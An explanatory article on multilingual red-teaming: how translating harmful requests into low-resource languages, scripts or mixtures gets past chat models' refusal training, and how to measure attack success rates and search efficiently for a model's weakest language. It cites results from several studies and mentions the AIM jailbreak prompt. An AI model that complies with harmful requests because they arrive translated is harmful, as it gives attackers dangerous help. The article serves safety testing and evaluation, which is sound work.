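# Adversarial search across languages for the weakest point of AI safety training

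## Refusal training and why it can fail in another language

A chat model is a large language model, a program that predicts text, which its developer has trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Developers also train these models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb or stealing someone's identity. This refusal training works better in some languages than in others. A model that declines a request in English will sometimes carry it out when the same request is written in Zulu, in Hindi with Latin letters, or in a sentence that mixes two languages.

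Researchers look for such failures by red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its failures before others do. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The simplest multilingual jailbreak is a translation attack, which translates a harmful request into another language. Much multilingual red-teaming is a search through many languages, scripts and mixtures of them for the one in which refusal fails most often.

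### Two stages of training

Chat models learn languages and learn to refuse requests at different stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text comes from the web, which is multilingual, so the model gains a working ability in many languages whether or not anyone set out to teach them.

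Refusal training comes afterwards and covers far less. For example, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, first trained open models on harmful requests answered with refusals, mixed with harmless requests answered helpfully so that the models would not learn to refuse too much. They then applied direct preference optimization, which shifts a model towards the better of two answers to the same request. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes how companies have often used reinforcement learning from human feedback for this second step. A separate model scores the answers in place of human judges, and the chat model learns to score well. Staff then try to break the trained model and patch the weaknesses they find.

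Most of the examples used in refusal training are in English. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so part of the evidence is indirect. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined top-ranked chat models on a public leaderboard. Of the 24 with a technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Safety research also focuses on English. At the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops in 2024, the survey counted 118 safety papers on English alone and 35 on everything else. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

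Cost explains some of this. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that native speakers are slow and expensive to recruit for such sensitive work, and that asking a language model to translate the harmful examples often fails because the model refuses. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) argues for auditing each language in existing multilingual datasets separately, since a dataset advertised as using professional native speakers may include languages that a machine translated and one person checked.

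### Mismatched generalization

A model can therefore understand requests in a language in which it doesn't reliably refuse harmful ones. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. An input lies outside what safety training covered but inside what pretraining covered, so the model understands the request and answers it as it would any other. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits. The models of 2023 had probably learned the encoding during pretraining, while their refusal examples probably contained nothing so unlike ordinary text. Wei and colleagues also listed translation as an instance. Yong and colleagues (2023) used the same term to explain why GPT-4 answered 79% of a set of harmful requests in at least one of four low-resource languages, but under 1% of them in English.

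A rival explanation is that models work badly in some languages and refusal is one of many abilities that get worse. Measuring refusal of harmful and harmless requests separately can test this. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) does so and finds that models refuse fewer harmful requests as training text gets scarcer, but often still answer harmless ones. This is what we would expect if the models could use the language but did not reliably refuse in it. It also suggests that attacks stop working when training text is too scarce, since a model that cannot read a language at all cannot give a harmful answer in it. The vulnerable languages are presumably those with enough text for the model to learn them but too little safety training. Compliance can vary widely between these languages even in a single model. One model in *Is Refusal Direction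 Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) complied with about 24% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

Wei and colleagues thought that scale alone would not fix this problem and might make it worse, because a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover. They proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they guard. The evidence since then is mixed. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 12 European languages, concludes that refusal does not transfer reliably from English, but that large models such as Llama-70B kept strong safety behaviour where smaller ones struggled. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned a perfect safety score both in English and across a set of four languages. The twelve other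 models lost an average of 0.03 points out of 1 when the test went beyond English, though four languages is a small sample.

A wider study by Neuwinger and colleagues had more mixed results. They tested eight open models on 200 harmful requests in 60 languages, including English. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama-3.3-70B complied with 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 1% throughout, although GPT-OSS-20B also refused nearly a third of the matching harmless requests. A model's compliance rate in English is therefore a poor guide to its rate in other languages, which can be higher or lower.

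### Low-resource languages and resource tiers

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. The term has little to do with the number of speakers. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts Bengali in its lowest resource tier, although Bengali has 285 million native speakers.

Studies sort languages into tiers to test whether refusal weakens as text gets scarcer, but they define the tiers differently. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) supplied the classes that many later papers use, which run from "The Left-Behinds", with virtually no usable text, up to "The Winners". Yong and colleagues (2023) grouped these classes into three tiers. Their low tier covers about 94% of the world's languages and 1.2 billion speakers, and their high tier covers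 1.5% of languages and 4.7 billion speakers. Deng and colleagues ranked a language as high if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, medium if between 0.1% and 1%, and low if less. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used four tiers.

| Study | Basis for the tiers | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues (2023) | Classes from Joshi and colleagues | Italian, Arabic, Hindi | Ukrainian, Thai, Bengali | Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Guarani |
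| Deng and colleagues | Share of Common Crawl | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Availability of training data | Spanish, Chinese, German | Arabic and Korean (second tier); Hindi and Swahili (third) | Yoruba, Zulu, Javanese |

Studies disagree about which resource tier Hindi, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili belong in, so a claim about "low-resource languages" is hard to interpret without knowing which study's classification it uses. The tiers also predict only roughly where refusal fails. Ifebi and colleagues found refusal far weaker in Swahili than in the other languages of its tier, and concluded that resource level is an imperfect proxy for risk.

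### How a translated safety test works

The basic test has changed little since 2023, and *Minionese* is a recent example. Ifebi and colleagues took 385 harmful English requests from AdvBench, a public collection used in many safety studies. To test a language such as Yoruba, they translated each request with Google Translate and gave the translation to the model. They set the model to always pick its most probable continuation, which removes most of the randomness from the result. They then filtered out answers that were not usable text, for instance because they were in the wrong language or shorter than 20 characters.

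They then translated the remaining answers back into English because their judge model, WildGuard, is less reliable on text in other languages. A judge model is a language model that decides whether an answer is harmful or a refusal. If WildGuard did not classify an answer as a refusal, the answer counted as a success for the attacker.

What comes out is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a compliant answer. For a set of requests *D* in one language, it is

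$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[\text{the model complies with } x]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the model complies and 0 if it does not. If 77 of the 385 Yoruba requests drew compliant answers, the rate would be 20%. The testers run the same requests in English too, and the difference between the two rates is the part that they attribute to the change of language.

The success rate depends on how a study treats unclear answers and what it counts as success. Suppose that 35 of the Yoruba answers were gibberish. Ifebi and colleagues drop such answers from the calculation, which would change the rate from 77 out of 385 (20%) to 77 out of 350 (22%), though they had almost none to drop. In their 2023 study, Yong and colleagues labelled such answers "unclear" and kept them in the total. The two teams also define success differently. Yong and colleagues had people read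 the answers, and counted one as a success only if it encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one step towards it. An answer that only explained what a computer virus is would fail that standard, but it would probably pass a rule that counts anything short of refusal. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and checked it against human readers. Agreement was good, at 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but two machine translations and an automatic judge still leave room for error.

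### Who has reason to care

Deng and colleagues distinguish people who run into the failure by accident from people who go looking for it. The first group are ordinary speakers of languages in which refusal training works less well. They write to a chatbot in the language they use at home and, without knowing it, get less protection than an English speaker would. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a case from Hausa, a major language of West Africa, in which GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products as safe for people. The same model stayed below 1% in the 60-language test, but tests made of translated English requests were unlikely to include a question about those products.

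The second group does not need to know the language. Anyone with a translation tool can translate an English request into another language and translate the answer back. Yong and colleagues therefore argued in 2023 that the shortage of safety data in a language such as Zulu, which once affected only its speakers, now affects anyone who might be harmed by what an attacker learns, in any country. Better translation makes this worse in one respect, since each language a translation service adds can then be used by people who cannot speak it.

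### Sampling languages and searching them

Our World in Data, drawing on the 2026 edition of the language catalogue Ethnologue, counts over 7,000 living languages. Most safety benchmarks, the fixed sets of requests on which researchers compare models, cover 10 to 20. According to the lists in *BabelSafe* (2026) and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), MultiJail and XSafety cover 10 each, LinguaSafe 12 and PolyGuardPrompts 17. M-ALERT has 75,000 prompts in five languages, all European and high-resource. RTP-LX covers 28 languages, and Neuwinger and colleagues cover 60, which is still less than 1% of the total. The true gap is smaller than these fractions suggest, because models have no useful ability in a great many of the 7,000 languages. Nobody has a good count of the languages in which they do.

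Testing also covers some languages far more than others. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) surveyed 51 general benchmarks, not limited to safety, covering 219 languages. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appeared in 19 or more datasets, while 48 languages appeared in only one.

A tester who wants to know how a model typically behaves can average its scores over a representative sample of languages, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. Finding out how badly the model can fail requires a search for its worst language, which an average can hide. The survey by Yong and colleagues shows this with older models that another team had scored for harmlessness in ten languages. Vicuna, an early open chat model, averaged 69 out of 100 but scored 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT averaged 86 and Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82, but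 ChatGPT scored 63 in its weakest language and PaLM-2 scored 70 in its own.

An attacker can choose the language, so the relevant number for security is the model's worst score across languages rather than its average. The worst score is also harder to estimate. Ten well-chosen languages may give a decent estimate of the average, but the worst score among them shows only that the model can fail at least that badly. Testing an eleventh language could make that worst score worse but never better.

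## What it means to search for the worst language

A tester searching for a model's worst language tries to maximize how often the model complies with harmful requests. They pick a way of rewriting the requests, measure the compliance rate, and keep looking for a way with a higher rate until they run out of queries.

Each way of rewriting a request, *a*, specifies the language, the script, any mixing of languages within the message, any translation chain (each translation made from the previous one) and any other jailbreak method. The search space *A* contains every way of rewriting that the tester allows, such as plain translation into Zulu or into Hindi written in Latin letters. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) laid out a similar space as a grid, with one cell for each combination of harm type and attack style.

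The score of a point is its attack success rate on a fixed set of *n* requests after the tester applies *a* to each one. The judge compares each answer with the original request because the rewritten version may hide the harmful intent, as Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*.

The tester wants the point with the highest true rate, within a query budget *B*:

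$$\max_{a \in A} R(a) \quad \text{using at most } B \text{ queries}$$

*R*(*a*) is the rate over all requests of the kind that matter, but the tester has only an estimate from *n* of them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers can interpret a success rate only after stating which population of requests it represents, what counts as success and what the attacker is allowed to do.

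If the tester varies only the language and translates everything plainly, the search finds the worst language in the strict sense. If scripts and jailbreak methods vary too, it finds the highest-scoring combination of language, script and method, and the language may contribute little to that score.

### Three numbers from one test

Researchers summarize multilingual tests with three numbers, and often call each of them the attack success rate. The average is the mean of the success rates in the individual languages, and the worst-language rate is the highest of those rates. The any-language success rate is the share of requests that succeed in at least one of the languages tried.

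The 2023 test of GPT-4 by Yong and colleagues produced all three rates. The average across their twelve languages other than English was about 16%, and the rate in Zulu, the worst language, was 53%. The 79% they reported was the any-language rate for Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. The average also depends on which languages are included, and would be 35% over those four alone.

The worst-language rate is always at least as high as the average. The any-language rate is at least as high as the worst-language rate, because every request that succeeds in the worst language has succeeded in at least one language.

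The gaps can be much larger on current open models. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the models on about 870 versions of each of their 200 requests, with up to 15 versions in each of 60 languages.

| Model | Average over languages | Worst language | Requests that succeeded in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 1.2% (Zulu) | 42.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 3.1% (Zulu) | 74.5% |
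| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 10.3% (Basque) | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 16.0% (Yoruba) | 100% |
| Apertus-70B | 13.0% | 24.0% (Hungarian) | 100% |

Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B have the same average, but at least one version got through for far more of the requests on GPT-OSS-20B. The last column reflects repeated tries as well as the choice of language, since an attacker would get up to 15 tries in each language, including English. Neuwinger and colleagues call it a cumulative, many-attempt measure and warn against reading it as the success rate of a single try.

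### Twenty equally safe languages

A made-up case shows how much the three numbers can differ by chance. Suppose a tester translates the same 100 requests into 20 languages, sends the model all 2,000 queries, and counts the successes. Suppose also that the model's true success rate is exactly 5% in every language, so there is no worst language to find.

The average is close to the true rate. The tester expects 100 successes in 2,000 queries, or 5%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

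The highest observed rate does not. The number of successes in one language varies around 5 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2. A single language has only a 6.3% chance of reaching 9 successes or more. With 20 languages, however, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.937²⁰, or about 73%. To get the expected value of the highest count, let *F*(*k*) be the probability that one language has *k* successes or fewer. Then

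$$E[\text{highest count}] = \sum_{k \ge 0} \left(1 - F(k)^{20}\right) \approx 9.4$$

The terms for *k* = 0 to 6 add up to almost exactly 7. The next five terms are 0.94, 0.73, 0.44, 0.21 and 0.08, and the rest add 0.04 in total. The tester should therefore expect the "worst language" to show a success rate of about 9.4%, nearly double the true rate.

The any-language rate is higher still. If a model complies 5% of the time in every language, a request fails in all 20 languages with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so it succeeds in at least one with probability of about 0.64.

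The 9.4% and the 64% both assume that successes are independent, meaning that a request that works in one language is no more likely to work in another. If the model complied with the same five requests in every language, all 20 scores and the any-language rate would be 5%. Real tests fall in between. The four low-resource languages in the GPT-4 test would have had an any-language rate of 84% if successes were independent, but the actual rate was 79%. For GPT-OSS-20B, 870 independent tries with a 0.4% chance of success each would have broken about 97% of the requests, but Neuwinger and colleagues observed 74.5%, so some requests must be much harder to get through than others.

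The any-language rate also rises with the number of languages tested. In the same example, it would be 40% with 10 languages and 95% with 60. Any-language rates from studies that test different numbers of languages therefore aren't comparable, even if the studies use the same requests and the same judge.

### Why the winner needs a second test

The extra 4.4 points in the example come from selection. The tester picked the language with the highest score, and that score was the highest partly by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

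Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on leaderboards, where researchers choose the best of many models instead of the worst of many languages. For each of 14 benchmarks, they ranked the models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The top-ranked models' scores were off by an average of 2.38 percentage points across the benchmarks. They estimated that the leaders' score on one coding leaderboard with 173 entries was 0.9 points too high, which is more than the usual margin by which a new entry took the lead in 2025.

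They also proved that, among candidates of equal ability, the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of test items. In the 20-language example, raising the number of requests from 100 to 1,000 would lower the expected highest rate from 9.4% to about 6.3%. Getting the inflation under one point would take roughly 1,700 requests per language, far more than most safety benchmarks contain. Adding languages increases the inflation. With 200 languages and still 100 requests each, the expected highest rate would be about 12%, so a wider search can report a higher rate without having found a weaker language.

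The remedy is to test the winning language again on new requests. In the example, its success rate would fall back to 5% on average, and the second test would add only 100 queries to the original 2,000. The requests have to be new because a model that always gives its most probable answer will produce the same successes on the old ones. If the model picks its words partly at random, repeating the old requests averages out that randomness but doesn't remove the luck of which requests were in the set.

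Holding requests back for a second test leaves the tester fewer for choosing the language. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomized experiments, separates two errors. One is the gap between the winner's score and the winner's own true rate. The other is the gap between the winner's score and the rate of the option that is truly the most extreme. Suppose that one of the 20 languages had a true rate of 8% and the rest 5%. The search could still pick one of the 5% languages by luck. A second test would then give about 5%, which is accurate for the chosen language but below the 8% rate of the worst one.

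Testers who cannot spare any requests to retest the winner can estimate the inflation instead. Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw smaller samples of the tasks, rank the models again on each sample, and measure how far the winner's score overshoots. They then scale that overshoot to the full set of tasks and subtract it from the winner's score. This cut the error at the top rank from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method is a good second choice, but it relies on assumptions about the tasks that a fresh test does not need.

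Neither method corrects a bad judge model. Searching for the highest score also favors the languages in which the judge makes the most mistakes, and those mistakes will probably recur on the fresh requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, warn that selecting among many answers amplifies false positives. For example, if a model refused every request and the judge mistook 1% of refusals for compliance, the model would have an any-language rate of about 18% over 20 languages.

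### Attackers who can try again

The average, worst-language and any-language rates apply to people in different positions. Ordinary users mostly write in their own language, so the rate for that language is the one that matters to them. The average represents users in general only if it weights each language by how many of them write in it, and researchers usually weight languages equally. The worst-language rate applies to an attacker who knows the model's weakest language and makes every request in it, trying each request once.

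The any-language rate describes an attacker who checks each answer and tries another language if the answer is no use. Yong and colleagues called this attacker an adaptive adversary when they combined their low-resource languages. The attacker must be able to recognize a good answer, which is easy for a phishing email but can be hard for a chemical procedure, where a wrong answer may look as convincing as a right one. The attacker must also avoid being caught by the company running the model, which may notice a string of refused requests. The any-language rate overstates the danger from an attacker who can't do both.

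Retrying also works without any translation. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful English requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. When the model answered each request once, none of the answers passed their strictest judge. When it answered each request 100 times, with ordinary randomness in its word choice, half of the requests drew at least one answer that passed. After reading the answers informally themselves, they put the share at about 42%. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%.

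A common comparison is therefore unfair. A study that tries 20 languages and compares the any-language rate with a single try in English credits translation with gains that may come from having 20 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mistake in research on other jailbreaks. One well-known study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but the first figure was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second on only one answer. An even comparison would give English as many tries as the other languages get in total, with some randomness in the answers or varied wording so that the tries differ. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also reporting success at several numbers of tries.

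### Spending a limited budget

Nobody can test the whole space. Take the 60 languages that Neuwinger and colleagues covered. A message can use one of them or mix two, which gives 60 + 1,770 = 1,830 choices. Suppose that each comes in two scripts, and that the text reaches its final form either directly or by way of one other language, which makes 60 routes. Add either no further jailbreak method or one of the 70 that Shukla and colleagues tried, for 71 options. The total is

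$$1{,}830 \times 2 \times 60 \times 71 \approx 15.6 \text{ million points}$$

At 100 requests per point, a full test would take about 1.56 billion queries, or 49 years at one answer per second. Many of these points would be near-duplicates, but the count leaves out mixtures of three languages, longer translation chains and different wordings. Even without changing the language, trying about 100 jailbreak methods on 1,000 requests would take roughly 100,000 queries, according to Shukla and colleagues.

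Every tester therefore has to divide their queries between exploration, which means trying points they know little about, and exploitation, which means sending more queries to the points that already look bad. Suppose there are 100 languages, the true success rate is 5% in 99 of them and 30% in the last, and the tester can send about 2,000 queries. Sending 100 requests in every language would take 10,000 queries. Instead, the tester could send 10 requests in each language, for 1,000 queries, and keep only the languages with at least two successes. The bad language passes this screen about 85% of the time. An ordinary language passes about 9% of the time, so on average eight or nine get through. Sending 100 new requests in each surviving language takes about 940 more queries and is easily enough to tell 30% from 5%.

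This procedure has a 15% chance of dropping the bad language after ten unlucky requests. A more cautious tester could keep every language with at least one success, which would retain the bad language 97% of the time. But about 40 ordinary languages would also pass, and the second round would take over 4,000 queries.

How much to explore depends on the searcher's goal. Shukla and colleagues borrow two goals from the mathematics of slot machines, in which a gambler must learn which machine pays best by playing them. In best-arm identification, the gambler only wants to find the best machine. In regret minimization, the gambler wants to lose as little as possible compared with playing the best machine from the start. An attacker seeking harmful answers is in the second position, since every query in a language where the model refuses is wasted. A safety tester is closer to the first and can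 explore more.

Prior knowledge can narrow the search, but it can also mislead. A tester who skips well-resourced languages, expecting low-resource ones to be weaker, would miss some failures. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested ten languages and found that English was the safest for the open models but one of the least safe for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Llama-3.3-70B complied almost as often in Japanese (14.5%) as in Yoruba (16.0%), its worst language in the 60-language test.

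### What a found failure proves

Suppose that the search settles on one language and that 40 of 100 fresh requests succeed in it. The tester can then be 95% confident that the true success rate in that language is above about 32%. The maximum over the whole search space is at least as high as the rate at any single point, so the same bound applies to it. Testing the chosen language on fresh requests therefore gives a lower bound on the true maximum, however the tester found the language and however few others they tried, provided that the judge grades the answers correctly.

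A search that finds no failures, however many requests it tries, cannot show that a model is safe in languages or scripts the search did not cover. If none of 100 requests succeeds in Thai, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate for plain Thai translations is below 3%, but this puts no limit on the rate in Lao, or in Thai written in Latin letters. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as a kind of "existence proof", producing examples that show a model can fail without measuring how common the bad behaviour is.

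Widening the search space can raise the true maximum but never lower it. If *A* is part of a larger space *A*′, then

$$\max_{a \in A} R(a) \le \max_{a \in A'} R(a)$$

because every point in the smaller space is still available in the larger one.

However, the maximum that a tester finds can go down. If the budget stays at 2,000 queries while the list grows from 20 languages to 200, each language gets 10 queries instead of 100, and the search may miss a failure that the narrower one would have caught. When a developer reports that a model's worst-language rate has fallen between versions, the model may have improved, or the search may have tested each language less thoroughly. Outsiders can tell which only if the developer tested both versions with the same search space, requests and budget.

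Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, offer a way to set up that comparison, though they developed it for searches over prompts that make a model perform better. They distinguish which candidate looked best in one search from how well the winner of a search with budget *B* performs, on average, on fresh data. For a multilingual test, the second quantity is the average success rate, on new requests, of the language that a search of that size selects. Plotting it against the budget gives a curve for each model. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, a bigger search would probably find a worse language. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the search may have reached the maximum or may keep returning to the same few languages.

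## Tests over fixed lists of languages, scripts and mixtures

The simplest search for a model's worst language runs the same translated test in every language on a list. A tester who also varies the script, or mixes languages, gets a grid with a row for each language and a column for each way of changing the text. The total number of queries is the number of cells times the number of requests. The tester sends as many queries in a language where the model always refuses as in one where it never does, but gets a success rate for every cell.

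### GPT-4 in twelve languages

The 2023 test of GPT-4 by Yong and colleagues is the best-known example. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from AdvBench into twelve languages, then sent the translations and the English originals, 6,760 queries in all, to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with no other jailbreak. They translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand.

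| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear | Complied, as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 75.6% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 48.8% |
| Hmong | 28.8% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86.2% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14.1% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Hebrew | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% | 7.2% |
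| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 6.6% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 93.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The study's well-known 79% is an any-language rate for four low-resource languages combined, and no single language comes near it. Later papers often miss this difference. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues, for example, compares the 79% with a rate "below 15%" for high-resource languages taken one at a time. The any-language rates were 79% for the low-resource group, 22% for the medium-resource group and 11% for the high-resource group, while the worst single languages in those groups scored 53%, 13% and 7%. By either measure, the low-resource rate was seven or eight times the high-resource rate, so the study's main conclusion holds.

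Its comparison with other jailbreaks is weaker. Yong and colleagues wrote that translation matched or beat the best jailbreaks of the time. One of those was AIM, a popular English role-play prompt, which succeeded on 56% of the requests in one try. Translating into Zulu alone did slightly worse, and translation beat AIM only when the attacker could try four languages.

The worst language also depends on what the tester does with unclear answers. About two thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 named the language or translated the request into English instead of answering it. Such answers are useless to an attacker, who would have done best with Zulu. But if the tester counts only clear answers, Hmong was far worse, with only 24 refusals in 174 answers. Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether bad translations or GPT-4's poor command of these languages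 caused the unclear answers.

Low-resource languages had the highest attack success rate in 15 of the 16 topics into which the team sorted the requests. In the other topic, the medium-resource group had an equally high rate because of a single language.

### MultiJail and its two scenarios

In the same year, Deng and colleagues used fewer requests but translated them more carefully. In a pilot, they machine-translated 15 requests into 30 languages and sent them to ChatGPT. About 11% of the answers were unsafe in high-resource languages, compared with 55% in low-resource ones. For the main test they used 315 requests, most of them from a set Anthropic had collected through its own red-teaming. Native speakers translated these into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample, with a target pass rate of over 97%. The resulting dataset, MultiJail, contains 3,150 requests, including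 the English ones.

The team ran the test on ChatGPT and GPT-4 in two scenarios. In the unintentional scenario, the model received only the translated request, as it might from an ordinary user. In the intentional scenario, the team put the English AIM prompt before the translated request.

| Unsafe answers | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English, request alone | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Average of nine other languages, request alone | 10.2% | 6.0% |
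| Any-language rate, request alone | 44.8% | 27.3% |
| English, with AIM | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| Average of nine other languages, with AIM | 80.9% | 40.7% |
| Any-language rate, with AIM | 99.4% | 79.0% |

Without the AIM jailbreak prompt, the models gave more unsafe answers in languages with fewer resources. GPT-4 answered unsafely to 3.6% of requests in high-resource languages, 4.1% in medium-resource ones and 10.2% in low-resource ones. With AIM, the differences between tiers shrank. ChatGPT's any-language rate was 94% for the high-resource group and 97% for the low-resource group. Deng and colleagues suggest that a strong jailbreak prompt affects the model's decision so much that the language has little influence. A tester who adds a jailbreak may therefore learn much less about which language is weakest.

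The 79.0% in the last row happens to equal the rate Yong and colleagues reported, but they used translation alone, while Deng and colleagues also needed an English jailbreak to reach it. With translation alone, Deng and colleagues got an any-language rate of only 22.9% across their three low-resource languages on the same version of GPT-4.

The choice of languages probably accounts for much of that gap. The results are close in languages that both studies tested, at 13.3% and 12.7% in Bengali and 2.7% and 3.5% in Chinese. But Yong and colleagues included Zulu and Scots Gaelic, while the low-resource group in MultiJail was Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The studies also used different requests and judges, which can have a large effect. AIM in English succeeded on 56% of the requests in one study and 28% in the other.

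### Small tests on newer models

Plain translation is less reliable against 2026 chatbots. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that single translated messages were ineffective against ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in four African languages, including Zulu.

Other small tests still find a gap. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The order matches the amount of text available in each language, but each figure comes from only 14 requests. The 95% confidence interval for Igala runs from about 16% to 61%, which includes the estimates for all four West African languages. The test is good evidence that Gemini refused less often in these languages than in English, but it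 is too small to show reliably that Igala was the worst.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 75 requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 tries (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The paper describes this as well below the 79% on GPT-4, but 9.3% is an average across languages, while 79% is the share of requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one language. For Llama, that share must be between 10.7% and 46.7%. It would be 10.7% if all the unsafe answers were to the same 8 requests that got them in the worst language, and 46.7% if all 35 were to different requests.

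### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, covers more languages than any of these tests. He ran ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages and counted a failure only if the model had answered the same request safely in English:

$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{\text{requests answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language}}{\text{requests answered safely in English}}$$

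Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 requests safely in English, and 24 of those 80 unsafely in Hausa. The bypass rate is 24/80, or 30%. The 20 requests it answered unsafely in English do not count, since an attacker has no need to translate them.

The average bypass rate across the languages ranged from 21.9% for the best of the ten models to 44.4% for the worst. A model that seems safe in English can thus fail on a fifth to almost half of the same requests after translation. Because these are averages, the rate in each model's worst language must be higher.

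The metric measures how much translation helps an attacker, not how safe a model is. A model that answers most harmful requests in English could have a low bypass rate. The metric also ignores requests that a model answers unsafely only in English, although *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that some models comply more often in English than in low-resource languages. Chance can inflate the metric too. If a model answered a random fifth of requests unsafely in every language, then it would answer about a fifth of the requests it had answered safely in English unsafely in Hausa. Its bypass rate would be about 20%, even though Hausa made no difference. Running the English requests a second time and treating that run as another language would show how much of a bypass rate comes from chance.

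Migone found that the risk is concentrated in a few language families and that this pattern is broadly similar across models. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), which describes a study with the same number of models and languages, identifies the families as Niger-Congo, which includes Yoruba and Zulu, and Nilo-Saharan. It reports that the odds of an unsafe answer are 60% to 90% higher in these languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If the Indo-European rate were 30%, the rate in the other two families would be about 41% to 45%. Basic word order, such as whether the verb comes before the object, made no meaningful difference.

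Welo Data sells multilingual training data and safety evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps. Welo Data (2026) announced that Migone, its vice president of research and innovation, would present the research at a technology conference in Qatar. The company says it took requests from existing sets such as AdvBench and MultiJail, translated them with commercial software, had people check samples of the translations, and scored the answers with an automated grader. It counted over 210,000 answers, or about 266 requests per model and language.

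The October 2026 paper is more cautious than the company's publicity. Its main warning is that the ranking of languages from safest to least safe is confounded with translation quality. Translation software sometimes produces degenerate text, such as a single repeated phrase, and does so more often in languages with little training data. All ten models received the same translations, so a bad translation could make all ten do badly in a language, which would then look dangerous for reasons unrelated to refusal training. Bad translations cannot so easily explain why one model is much weaker than the others in a particular language. Migone found that these differences between models were statistically significant and remained after every control he applied. They are therefore better evidence of real safety gaps than the ranking of languages that the models share.

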